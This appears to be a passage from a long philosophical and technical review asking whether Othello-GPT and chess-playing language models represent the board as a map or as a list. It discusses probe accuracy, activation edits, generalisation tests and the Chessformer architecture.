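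The flip entry allows a test that would be impossible if the code had only one entry per square. "D4 was flipped this turn" implies "D4 is theirs", so the two entries could contradict each other. Researchers could change D4 to "mine", using an ownership direction that doesn't overlap with the flip direction, and then read the flip entry in later layers. If it still indicated that the latest move had flipped D4, the model would contain incompatible information about the square, as in Camp's example of the uncorrected sentence about the post office. This would show that the encoded position does not update as a single whole, but it would not show whether the format is a map or a list, because a map with separate markers for discs and flips could fail in the same way.

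The flip entry also makes it risky to count further entries. *othello gpt 1* found that probes could read the board before the latest move almost as well as the current one. This need not mean that the model stores two boards. Let *m* be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let *c* be 1 for a disc that the latest move captured and 0 for any other. From the point of view of the player about to move, the earlier ownership of any disc already on the board was

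*m* + 2*c*

A linear probe can calculate this sum from the current board and the flips, so it could recover the previous board even if the model had no separate code for it.

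## What errors and generalisation show

Othello-GPT's mistakes could be more informative than its successes, because a map and a list would both lead it to the same moves when it gets a position right. On Camp's account, moving one symbol on a map changes its spatial relations to everything else, while changing one sentence can leave the rest as they were. If damp shrinks one corner of a town plan, for example, every street in that corner shifts. A map-like encoding of the board should therefore produce distortions that neighbouring squares share, and a list should produce isolated wrong entries.

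### Do wrong squares cluster?

The prediction that errors in a map will cluster holds only if neighbouring squares share part of their code. On an ordinary board diagram each disc is a separate marker, so one can be wrong without affecting the next. The rules of Othello also make errors cluster in a list. If the model misses a capture along D4, E4 and F4, it will misread all three discs. Errors on squares that are close together but not on the line of any recent capture would therefore help distinguish a map from a list. Lee and colleagues found that neighbouring squares tend to have similar vectors, which makes such errors worth looking for.

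Nobody appears to have measured where Othello-GPT's errors fall on the board. Researchers more often sort errors by the rule they break, as *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) does for chess. Illegal moves are also hard to trace to their cause. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), another study of chess models, clearly attributes only two of its error types to a wrong board state. Most of the others could equally come from a failure to apply the rules or from a wrong record of the moves.

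Counting the boards that a probe reads perfectly would be a crude first check. If the probe reads each square correctly 99.6% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 64 squares right in 0.996⁶⁴, or 77%, of positions. A higher share at a given stage of the game would mean that errors cluster on the same boards, though missed captures alone could cause that.

The closest result to a shared distortion is in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, for which Baldwin trained a model of the same design on 5 million games. In one position, he changed A1 from white to black, which should not have affected the legal moves. The probe's reading for B2, A1's diagonal neighbour, also turned black, and the model wrongly gave B4 a low probability. The probe's directions were more similar for adjacent squares than for distant ones. Baldwin leaves open whether the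 model's own directions overlap or the probe picked up correlations between squares.

The drop in B4's probability shows that the added vector changed how the model treated B2. But a probe trained on correlated squares can learn a direction for A1 that includes part of B2's direction, even if the model represents the two squares separately. In that case, Baldwin accidentally edited two entries in a list. Li and colleagues also found little sign that spillover was a general problem for edits.

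### Legal moves before the full board

Researchers, including Singh and colleagues, usually describe Othello-GPT as first updating the board and then using it to find the legal moves. To check this order, Nanda and colleagues found, for each move of a game, the earliest layer at which their linear probes read all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the model's output matrix to the residual stream after each layer, as if that layer were the last, and found the earliest layer at which the top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, the model often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one at which the probes could read the full board, and this became more common as the game went on.

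Getting 64 squares right is harder than getting a handful of moves right, so the comparison was repeated with looser standards for the board. One required only 90% of the squares to be correct. Another required only a minimum set of squares that make each legal move playable, which is lenient because it ignores the squares that make other moves illegal. The legal moves still came before the board in many late positions.

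Late in the game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves. The first layer already separates empty squares from occupied ones almost perfectly, so a simple rule could then identify many of the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model might combine "empty" with features such as being on the edge or being surrounded by the player's own discs. Across the game as a whole, rough predictions appear in the early layers. When they applied the output matrix after the first layer, the top move was illegal 21.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for a random network. After the fifth layer, it was illegal 4.9% of the time.

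The probes' accuracy also drops near the end of the game, and in a growing share of positions no layer has the whole board right. Nanda and colleagues can't tell whether the model represents late boards less accurately because it has shortcuts, or learned the shortcuts because it represents late boards poorly. *MetaOthello* offers a parallel for the first explanation. One of its models was trained on both ordinary Othello and the variant in which players delete outflanked discs. After about twelve moves, hardly any sequences are still legal in both games, and on those that are, the model kept an accurate board for ordinary Othello while its board for the variant became less accurate. With another pair of games, whose sequences stay ambiguous for longer, the model maintained both boards.

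Yet the board still affects the predictions late in the game, since edits to it after move 30 leave about as few errors as edits in general. Nanda and colleagues propose that the model has several circuits for finding legal moves, or that early layers make a quick guess and later layers use the board to refine it.

So the model does not always compute the whole board before it predicts a move. The encoded board is one of several sources of information it uses, although editing that board can still change the prediction. This is compatible with either format, but it affects how researchers should test for a map. If they removed the board-like layout and the model still predicted legal moves late in the game, the shortcuts might be the reason, so the early and middle game would be a fairer test.

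### Different routes to the same board

A model that encodes the board should treat two games alike if they lead to the same position with the same player to move. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) on the two models Li and colleagues trained.

Their *compression* test starts with two different games that reach the same board. They sampled 30 continuations from the model after the first game, using only moves with a probability above 1%. They then checked whether each of those moves also had a probability above 1% after the second game. If any move failed, the pair scored zero.

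The *distinction* test starts with two different boards after the same number of moves. Some continuations are legal from the first board but not from the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also accepts from the first board and rejects from the second. Precision is the share of continuations the model accepts only from the first board that are in fact legal only from that board.

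| Model | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on synthetic games, the one usually called Othello-GPT, scores almost perfectly. The model trained on championship games fails, and its compression score of zero is no better than an untrained network's. But the scoring can penalise a model for learning strategy, since a weak but legal move might have a probability of 1.1% after one game and 0.9% after another that reaches the same position, which puts it on either side of the 1% cutoff.

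In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Vafa and colleagues let each model play whole games but sometimes replaced its chosen move with a random legal one. The table gives the share of games in which every move was legal.

| Moves replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Synthetic games | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

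Choosing the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability produced similar results. The championship model's collapse is less surprising given that about 5% of its top predictions are illegal even on ordinary tournament games. If such errors were independent, only about one full game in twenty would be free of them, which matches the result for 10% replacement. The model probably scored perfectly without replacements because those games stay close to familiar ones.

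These results support the claim that Othello-GPT tracks the position, but they also give reason not to extend that claim to every model trained on Othello. They can't show which format the model uses, because the tests measure only its predictions. Any system that always computes the legal moves correctly would pass, whether it used a map, a list or neither.

### Boards or sets of legal moves

A model trained only to predict legal moves can do so without distinguishing boards that allow the same moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether Othello models group such boards together. They trained several networks, including a 12-layer transformer, and examined how the networks learned new tasks.

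Researchers built 100 datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset they gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, so games that reached the same board had the same label. They trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset and compared the copies' answers on other games. If the model generalises by board, each copy should give the same answer for games that reach the same board, and the answers for different boards should be unrelated. A score of 1 means the model fits this pattern perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than an uninformative model. All the games were ten-move openings made by reordering one set of moves, so the model could not succeed just by recognising which moves had occurred.

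| Score | No Othello training | Othello training |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same answer | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Different boards, unrelated answers | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Different boards with the same legal moves | not reported | 0.458 |
| Different boards with different legal moves | not reported | 0.625 |

Othello training did not make the transformer treat identical boards more alike, and it made different boards harder to tell apart. The last two rows suggest that the model groups boards partly by their legal moves. But 0.458 is well above zero, so the model still distinguishes between boards with the same legal moves.

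In a related experiment, Vafa and colleagues further trained Mamba models, which have a different architecture, to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board contained mistakes, it often allowed exactly the same moves as the true one. The researchers conclude that such models often recover "enough of" the board to calculate the legal moves.

The test of different boards treats every board as a state with nothing in common with any other, so two boards that differ on one square should get unrelated answers. A model that encodes the board square by square will have nearly the same activations for both and will tend to give them the same label. Maps and lists of propositions both have parts that recur from board to board, so a low score for separating boards is not good evidence against either. The score for identical boards is harder to dismiss, although Othello-GPT's stream also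 holds information about past moves and flips, and a model learning a new task from only 100 examples could rely on that information.

Vafa and colleagues also trained their models on three properties of the board that do not directly concern legality. The table gives the transformer's accuracy.

| Task | No Othello training | Othello training |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
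| Whether Black has more discs in the top half or the bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Which colour has more discs on the edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Training on Othello clearly helped here, especially with counting each colour's discs across the whole board. This would be surprising if the model had learned only sets of legal moves. However, the method cannot show how the board is laid out inside the model, because it depends only on which boards are the same. The researchers consider it an advantage that equivalent representations give the same result.

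### After an illegal move

The games in these tests were legal up to the point where the model made its own predictions. Cao and colleagues instead used games with an illegal move in the record. Othello-GPT makes few illegal moves itself (885 of the 1,000 complete games they sampled from it had none), so they took legal games and replaced one move in each with an illegal one, leaving the rest unchanged.

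Besides their linear probes for legality, they developed a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the stream vector travels from one move to the next:

*d*ₜ = ‖**x**ₜ − **x**ₜ₋₁‖

They compared each step's length with the usual length at that stage of legal games, then compared the four steps from the suspect move onwards with the four before it. Steps after an illegal move tend to be unusually short. Given one illegal and one legal move, the detector ranks them correctly about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It does best on moves that outflank nothing (76%) and worse on moves to occupied squares (60%). Measuring the steps in the features of one type of sparse autoencoder raises the overall figure to 75%. The distributions still overlap a great deal, and at the best threshold the basic detector catches 66% of illegal moves and passes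 68% of legal ones. The linear probe reaches 94%, so the activations contain much more information about legality than step length does.

Cao and colleagues measured how far the activations drift from those of the original game after an illegal move and after a different legal move. When the model generated its own continuation, the two drifts were soon about equal, with a gap of less than 0.5% beyond the eighth move. An illegal move thus seems to cause no lasting breakdown. However, equal distances could correspond to very different errors on the board, and what happens to the encoded board remains unknown because the researchers did not read the individual squares after an illegal move.

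Decoding those squares would directly test for shared distortions. Suppose the record includes a move to an empty square that outflanks nothing. A list could gain one disc and stay the same elsewhere, whereas a map with a shared layout might also give worse readings for nearby squares unrelated to the move. The early rules would complicate the result, because at least one neuron pushes discs towards "theirs" without checking for a disc at the far end of the line. An illegal move could therefore recolour a whole line in either format.

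### The patchwork objection

Sceptics can argue from these findings that the models may have neither a map nor a list, only a collection of shortcuts good enough to predict legal moves. Othello-GPT has many rule-like neurons tied to particular squares, it often finds late-game moves before it has computed the full board, and similar models partly group boards by their legal moves. Vafa and colleagues (2025) take this view of their own Othello models and cite the "bag of heuristics" analysis in support. On this view, probes find most of a board because many facts that matter for legality are also facts about squares.

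Beckmann and Queloz, like Freeborn, hold instead that Othello-GPT has an internal model of the board. The sceptic's findings don't refute this, because a representation need not be perfect or always in use. A street map still represents the streets if one corner is out of date or if its owner doesn't consult it on a familiar route. Mistakes can even be evidence of a representation, if the system's behaviour follows from them. Baldwin edited his model's encoding of whose turn it was, and the later layers rebuilt the board with a few wrong squares. The model then gave high probability to two illegal moves, which Baldwin links to the faulty board.

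Crude shortcuts also don't easily explain how accurately the model encodes the board. Nanda and colleagues report that guessing each square's most common state at each point in the game gets only 61.8% of squares right, compared with 99.6% for their probes.

Baldwin's other main experiment is even harder for the sceptic to explain. He took a board from a different game and used the inverse of his probe's matrix to calculate 512 numbers that encode its 64 squares. He then replaced the entire stream vector at the latest move with those numbers, which deleted everything else there, including any partial results from shortcuts. In about 28,000 tests, the edit worked best after layers 4 and 5. In the example he shows, the model still clearly separated legal moves on the new board from illegal ones, although its probabilities were less even than usual. Attention heads could still fetch information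 from earlier moves, but those moves came from the old game and would have favoured the old board. The later layers can therefore find legal moves from little more than an encoded board.

The patchwork objection is much stronger for the championship model, though it has some force for Othello-GPT's late game. It also counts more against a map than against a list. A list is easily compatible with a patchwork of separate rules, because each rule can read the few entries it needs, and an error in one entry need not affect the others. A map is also compatible with a patchwork, but the more predictions the model makes without using the spatial layout, the fewer that layout can help explain.

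## Evidence from chess

Unlike Othello, chess has six types of piece on each side (pawn, knight, bishop, rook, queen and king), so a square can be in 13 states, counting empty. Chess pieces also move, and a knight is still the same knight on its new square. Researchers can therefore ask whether a chess model uses the same part for "knight" on every square, and whether it keeps track of squares or of pieces. They have also trained most of their chess models on games between people, while Othello-GPT learned from random games.

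Some facts about a chess position don't belong to any location on the board. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) uses 75 labels to describe a position, 64 for squares and 11 for facts such as whose turn it is, which castling moves are still available, and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. Camp holds that a mapmaker can ascribe markers only to locations. A count of moves has no location, so a complete encoding of a chess position could be at most a map supplemented with information in another form.

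### Asking a model where the pieces are

Toshniwal and colleagues began this line of research in 2021 with *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. They tested board tracking with prompts rather than probes. They wrote each move as a starting square and an ending square, with one token per square, so a bishop's move from f1 to b5 became "f1b5". A prompt could therefore stop halfway through a move. After six opening moves, they added "f1" and checked which square the model predicted next. The bishop on f1 could go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. A prediction of g1 would suggest that the model had not tracked that the piece was a bishop.

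They also tested whether the model could name the square of a given type of piece. During training they inserted the letter of the moving piece before a random 15% of moves, so that they could later prompt the model with "N" for knight. In the same position, the right answers were f3 and b1, where White's knights stood. On 1,000 test prompts taken from 51 to 100 moves into a game, a 12-layer model trained on 200,000 games always named the square of a piece of the requested type that could legally move.

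So the model could identify the piece on a given square and the square a given piece was on. This doesn't show whether it stores a map or a list of propositions. You can find out who is in seat 12 and where Anna is sitting from either a seating chart or an alphabetical guest list with seat numbers.

### Karvonen's models

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen examined the internals of two models he had trained. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, the other has 16 layers and 50 million, and both have a 512-dimensional residual stream. He trained them on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, written in ordinary chess notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"), which the models read one character at a time. This notation gives the type of piece and its destination but usually not its starting square.

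The 8-layer model's moves were legal 99.6% of the time and the 16-layer model's 99.8%. They scored 46% and 64% against the weakest level of Stockfish, a leading chess program. That level has a chess rating of roughly 1300 Elo. The models weren't repeating games from the training data, since all 100 games that Karvonen sampled had departed from it by the tenth turn.

He then trained a linear probe for each square to choose among the 13 states. The best probes classified 99.1% of squares correctly in the 8-layer model and 99.6% in the 16-layer model, compared with about 75% for models with random parameters. Pieces that have never moved account for little of this accuracy. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* reports that leaving out empty squares and pieces on their starting squares lowers a linear probe's F1 score only from 0.99 to 0.98. Accuracy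 peaked at layer 6 in the 8-layer model but reached a similar level only at layer 12 in the 16-layer model, so the larger model evidently doesn't compute the board as early as it can and then use the remaining layers to choose a move.

Accuracy per square can overstate how well a model tracks the board. If errors were independent, a model with 99.1% accuracy per square would get only 56% of boards entirely correct. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, point out that an otherwise correct board with a missing king still has over 98% of its squares right, although the position is nonsensical. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write out the board from a record of moves. They then generated random four-move continuations that were legal on GPT-4o's board and checked whether they were legal on the true one. About 60% were legal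 after 5 moves of the game, but only 1.5% after 50. Unlike a count of correct squares, this score reflects how errors affect play, but neither measure depends on how the model encodes the board.

### "Mine" or "White's"?

*Measuring Progress* cites Karvonen for the claim that, as in Othello, linear probes on chess models succeed for "mine" and "yours" but fail for "white" and "black". His experiments don't establish this.

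In his paper, Karvonen trained one group of probes on positions where White was to move and another on positions where Black was. When White is to move, every white piece is "mine" and every black piece is "yours", so labelling pieces by colour divides them in the same way as labelling them "mine" or "yours". These probes therefore cannot show which labels the model uses. *Measuring Progress* read the board only at the full stops in the notation, which come just before White's moves, so its data can't show this either.

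The only relevant comparison is in Karvonen's blog post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024). A single probe for white and black pieces, trained on both players' moves, scored 86%, while probes trained on one player's moves reached 99.2%. But the 86% probe also had a harder task, because it had to work at both the full stop before White's moves and the space before Black's. The comparison lacks a control, a single probe for "mine" and "yours" trained on both players' moves, which Nanda and colleagues did train for Othello.

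In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity found evidence against the claim. They trained linear probes for fixed colours on both players' moves. In a 12-layer model trained on 16 million Lichess games, these probes classified 97.0% of all squares correctly, and 91.8% of the squares that held a piece or that the probe classified as holding one. The two figures imply that such squares made up about 37% of the total. If the share was similar in Karvonen's data, his probe, which was 86% accurate over all squares, was right on only about 62% of them.

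So probes for white and black can work quite well on a chess model. The simplest explanation is that this model encodes colour directly, perhaps alongside ownership. But a probe that detected only piece types might still identify many colours correctly from the square, since a pawn on e2 is almost certainly White's. Researchers would have to measure how accurate a probe could be this way, as Garg did for Othello with his floor. The two models also differ in size and notation, and Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer.

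A direct test would be to apply the probe trained on White's moves to Black's moves. The code would be player-relative if the probe's "white knight" output then picked out black knights, and would use fixed colours if it still picked out white ones. Nanda ran this test on Othello-GPT, but nobody appears to have published it for chess.

Karvonen guesses that his model learns one program for choosing moves and uses it for both players. Labelling the pieces "mine" and "yours" is enough to make this possible in Othello but not in chess, where White's pawns move up the board and Black's move down. A player's pawn on e4 can advance to e5 if the player is White and to e3 if the player is Black. To use one program for pawns, the model would also have to flip the board vertically for one of the players, so that it represented White's pawn on e2 and Black's pawn on e7 in the same way.

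In such a model, the places themselves would move when the viewpoint changed, as they do on a navigation screen but not in Othello-GPT. Researchers could test for this by comparing the direction for "my pawn is on e2" at White's moves with the direction for "my pawn is on e7" at Black's moves.

### Taking a piece off the board

To test whether the model uses the encoded board, Karvonen deleted pieces from that board. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the model was about to move. If it was a pawn on c2, for example, he subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn" on c2 from the residual stream, without changing the game record. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without the pawn.

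| Model | Moves judged on | Legal without the edit | Legal with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | board without the piece | 41.0% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers | board without the piece | 40.5% | 92.0% |
| 16 layers | original board | 99.9% | 85.4% |

Choosing the best strength for each edit raised the success rate to about 98%. Editing just one layer of the smaller model worked at most 85.5% of the time, in the middle layers. In the last layer it worked 42.5% of the time, hardly better than no edit.

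These edits also come closest to the absence test, because Karvonen only subtracted the marker for the piece. He also tried adding the direction for "blank", which gave slightly worse results. The last two rows of the table show that at least 6.6% of the larger model's moves (92.0 minus 85.4) were legal only on the board without the piece. Such a move has to land on the vacated square or pass over it, so the model sometimes treated that square as empty.

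A map would behave this way, but subtracting "my pawn" may have pushed the activations towards "empty" as well as removing the pawn marker, because a probe for c2 is trained to distinguish a pawn from the alternatives, and the usual alternative on c2 is an empty square. A cleaner test would remove everything the probe can detect about c2, including whether it is empty.

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) repeated the deletions on a 12-layer model trained on 94 million Lichess games. Over nearly 500,000 edits, the model gave 88.8% of its probability to moves that would be legal without the deleted piece, compared with 41% without an edit. Adding a random vector of the same length left the model's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time. The edits worked best in layers 3 to 7, although probes decoded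 the board most accurately in layers 7 and 8.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in most of their 24 models. They calculated which small change to the last layer's activations would most improve the decoding of the board and which would most improve the prediction of the next token, and found that the two changes were almost at right angles. But edits to the last layer also fail in Karvonen's model and in Othello models, so their result is compatible with the board having a causal role in the middle layers.

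They also had an opponent choose legal moves that made the probe's reading as inaccurate as possible. In about 81% of the cases where this led the Lichess model to make an illegal move, the board that the probe decoded showed the move to be illegal. In those cases the model had the information it needed to avoid the mistake, at least by the last layer. Such mistakes are weak evidence about whether the model encodes the board as a map or a list, because they seem to arise after the encoding or before it is complete.

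### Unfamiliar positions

Human chess games cover a small, repetitive set of positions, so a model might predict much of the board from common patterns. Karvonen tested his models on games that began with 20 random moves. The larger model's score against Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%, and the smaller model's fell from 49.6% to 15.7%.

Much of this drop comes from the models predicting weak play rather than losing track of the pieces. They predict how a game will continue, and a game with 20 random moves looks like one between weak players. A probe for the players' strength classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. Karvonen calculated the difference between the average activations in strong and weak players' games and added it to the models' activations. This raised the models' scores to 43.2% and 31.3%, which would hardly be possible if the models no longer encoded the position.

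However, unfamiliar positions make rule-breaking more common. In another experiment by Balogh and Jelasity, an opponent always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. When games began with openings from the training data, the Lichess model failed in about 39% of them, either by making an illegal move or by wrongly predicting that the game was over. The failure rate rose to 67% when games began with 20 random moves and 86% when they began with 60.

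Walker and Lyons found a similar difference in models they trained to output all 75 labels after every move. On human games, accuracy had largely levelled off at about 18 million parameters. On random games of the same length, architectures still performed differently at about 43 million. At the two smallest sizes, transformers did much worse than recurrent networks, which update a stored state after each move.

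Human players often put the same pieces on the same squares, such as a castled king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2. An orderly layout in a chess model could therefore come from correlations between squares, even more easily than in Othello. Researchers looking for a map should also check whether the layout appears in models trained on random games.

### Are there common parts for "knight" and "mine"?

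Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares make 768 combinations, or 736 without pawns on the first and last rows, where they can never stand. The residual stream in Karvonen's models has only 512 numbers, so the directions for these combinations cannot all be linearly independent. Othello-GPT has only 192 such directions, few enough that they could all be independent.

Reusing parts would save space. For each square, a model could have one direction for "occupied", one for the contrast between the two sides, and five to tell the six piece types apart. That makes 7 × 64 = 448 directions, which would fit. But a model can also manage with hundreds of unrelated directions that overlap, since at most 32 pieces are on the board at once. Limited space is therefore a reason to expect shared parts, but it doesn't show that the model uses them.

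Davis and colleagues appear to have run the only direct test. Besides their probes for all 13 states, they trained separate probes for colour alone and type alone. They then compared each piece's direction with every sum of a colour direction and a type direction. Each piece's direction was most similar to the sum for its own colour and type, so "white knight" was closest to "white" plus "knight". They conclude that the code for a piece is approximately the sum of a part for its colour and a part for its type. The journal version, published in March 2026, keeps this conclusion but leaves out the experiment.

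The pattern would appear even if the representations of different pieces shared no components. Suppose each of the 12 possible pieces on a square has its own direction, and these directions are perpendicular and equally long. A probe for "knight" has to respond to both white and black knights, so it will point roughly along the sum of their directions. A probe for "white" will point roughly along the sum of the six white directions. The table compares this case with one in which each piece's direction is the sum of a colour part and a type part, with all the parts perpendicular and equally long.

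| Sum compared with "white knight" | Similarity, unrelated directions | Similarity, common parts |
|---|---|---|
| white + knight | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| white + bishop | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| black + knight | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| black + bishop | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The correct combination scores highest in both columns, so the comparison depends on how high that score is. A better test would use only the directions for whole pieces. If these directions share a component for colour, subtracting "black knight" from "white knight" should leave about the same vector as subtracting "black bishop" from "white bishop". If the directions are unrelated, the two differences should be perpendicular.

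Even a positive result would not show whether the common part stands for "white" or "mine". Davis and colleagues trained separate probes for each stage of a move, such as White's starting square or Black's ending square, so the player to move was always the same for each of their move probes.

No published test seems to address whether representations of a knight on different squares share a common component. Karvonen and Davis et al. each trained a separate probe for every square. Lee et al. designed tensor product probes that can address this question, but applied them to Othello. The method might be more informative on Karvonen's chess models. A linear map can turn Othello's 192 directions exactly into products of squares and states even if the directions are unrelated, but it cannot do this for 736 unrelated directions in the chess models' 512 dimensions.

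When Karvonen edited out the pawn on c2, the probes' readings of the other pawns also became less distinct. This could mean that the model's representation of "my pawn on c2" contains a part shared by all pawns. The same effect would occur if unrelated directions overlapped for lack of space, or if the probe had learned that pawns tend to stand in certain formations. If a shared part is the cause, the edit should affect the readings of distant pawns more than those of nearby knights.

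### A piece with a location, or a square with an occupant

Researchers use probes to read what is on a square such as f3, but a model could instead record where each knight is. In chess books, a diagram shows what is on each square, while a line such as "White: Kg1, Nf3" gives the location of each piece.

The encoding could be a map or a list whether it is organized by square or by piece. A map can start from places, as a seating chart does, or from things, as a map with labelled pins does. A list can likewise contain "f3 holds a knight" or "the knight is on f3". Greenberg's account of maps, in which locations pick out the objects, fits organization by square slightly better.

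Whether the model stores a location for each piece or an occupant for each square matters more when a piece moves. With one location per piece, a move changes a single entry, and a king cannot be in two places. With one occupant per square, a move changes two entries, and an incomplete update can leave two copies of the king or none. Researchers could add a white king on g1 to the model's representation without removing the one on e1, and see whether the model predicts moves for both. This would show whether the model stores the board by square or by piece, but not whether it stores a map or a list, since either can contain two white kings.

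The existing edits fit a square-first code. In an example from Davis and colleagues, White has advanced a pawn to e4 and Black has replied with a pawn to d5. The model gave a 75.8% probability to capturing the d5 pawn. They then made four separate changes to the encoded position, removing black pawns from d5 and e7 and adding black pawns on d7 and e5. White's e4 pawn was now blocked, and the model gave a 76% probability to moving the d2 pawn. However, a piece-first code might respond to the same four changes, since "this pawn is on d5" and "d5 holds a pawn" could have the same direction.

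Knights offer a way to tell a code organised by squares from one that follows individual pieces. White's knights start on b1 and g1, and they can swap places during a game without changing the position. A code that follows individual pieces would register the swap, but a code organised by squares would have no reason to. Davis and colleagues found that different games leading to the same board have similar stream vectors, with a cosine similarity 0.04 above average before the first layer and 0.70 above average after the last. They did not look separately at games in which identical pieces had swapped places. A probe could be trained to read whether the knight on f3 began on g1 or b1. Success would not be conclusive, because the stream may also hold a record of earlier moves, but failure in the layers where edits work would count against a code that follows individual pieces.

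### A model that starts with the board

All these models have to work out the board from moves, but the transformer in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) receives the board itself. Its input is 64 tokens, one per square, each recording the piece on that square now and in the seven previous positions. The board is always turned to face the player about to move, which is the change of viewpoint that a single program for both colours' pawns would need. The model outputs a score for every pair of starting and destination squares.

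Spatial relations enter through attention. In an ordinary attention head, the weight that one token gives another depends on a comparison of their contents. Chessformer adds a second number for every pair of squares:

attention score = match between contents + bias for this pair of squares

The model calculates these 64 × 64 biases separately for each position by mixing templates it learned in training. In one example, a white rook stands on c1. The contents term gives more weight to important pieces, and the bias gives more weight to squares a rook's move away. Together they direct attention from c1 to a black knight on c5.

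The design added over 100 Elo points to Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. A version with 79 million parameters predicted human moves with 57.1% accuracy, while the previous best model reached 55.9% with 355 million parameters.

Chessformer clearly passes the use test in one sense, since relations between squares directly affect its calculations. But it resembles the program with labelled facts more than the one with an array. Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so the model must get the relations between squares from its biases, which serve as a table of neighbours. If someone renumbered the 64 tokens and reordered every weight tied to them to match, the model would choose the same moves. One could also change the bias from c1 to c5 without changing the bias from c5 to c1. Camp thinks maps rule out partial updates of this kind.

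A convolutional network, such as the earlier human-move predictor Maia, is closer to the array, because a piece's neighbours depend only on its position in the grid. Even an architecture built around the geometry of chess can store that geometry as a table, and there is even less reason to expect a model trained only on moves to store it as a layout.

These models would be useful for checking proposed tests for a map. Researchers know where Chessformer's spatial relations are and can alter them without changing the pieces. If a test could not detect that change, there would be little point in applying it to Karvonen's models.

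Chessformer also suggests that the layout tests used for Othello would need to change for chess. Monroe and colleagues criticise an earlier transformer, which numbered the squares in a single line, for having its weakest attention between opposite corners, even though a bishop can move from one to the other in one turn. Two squares can be one move apart for a bishop and several for a king, and a knight can't move to any adjacent square. A chess model might therefore arrange squares by which pieces can move between them, and a test that measured only rows and columns would miss that arrangement.
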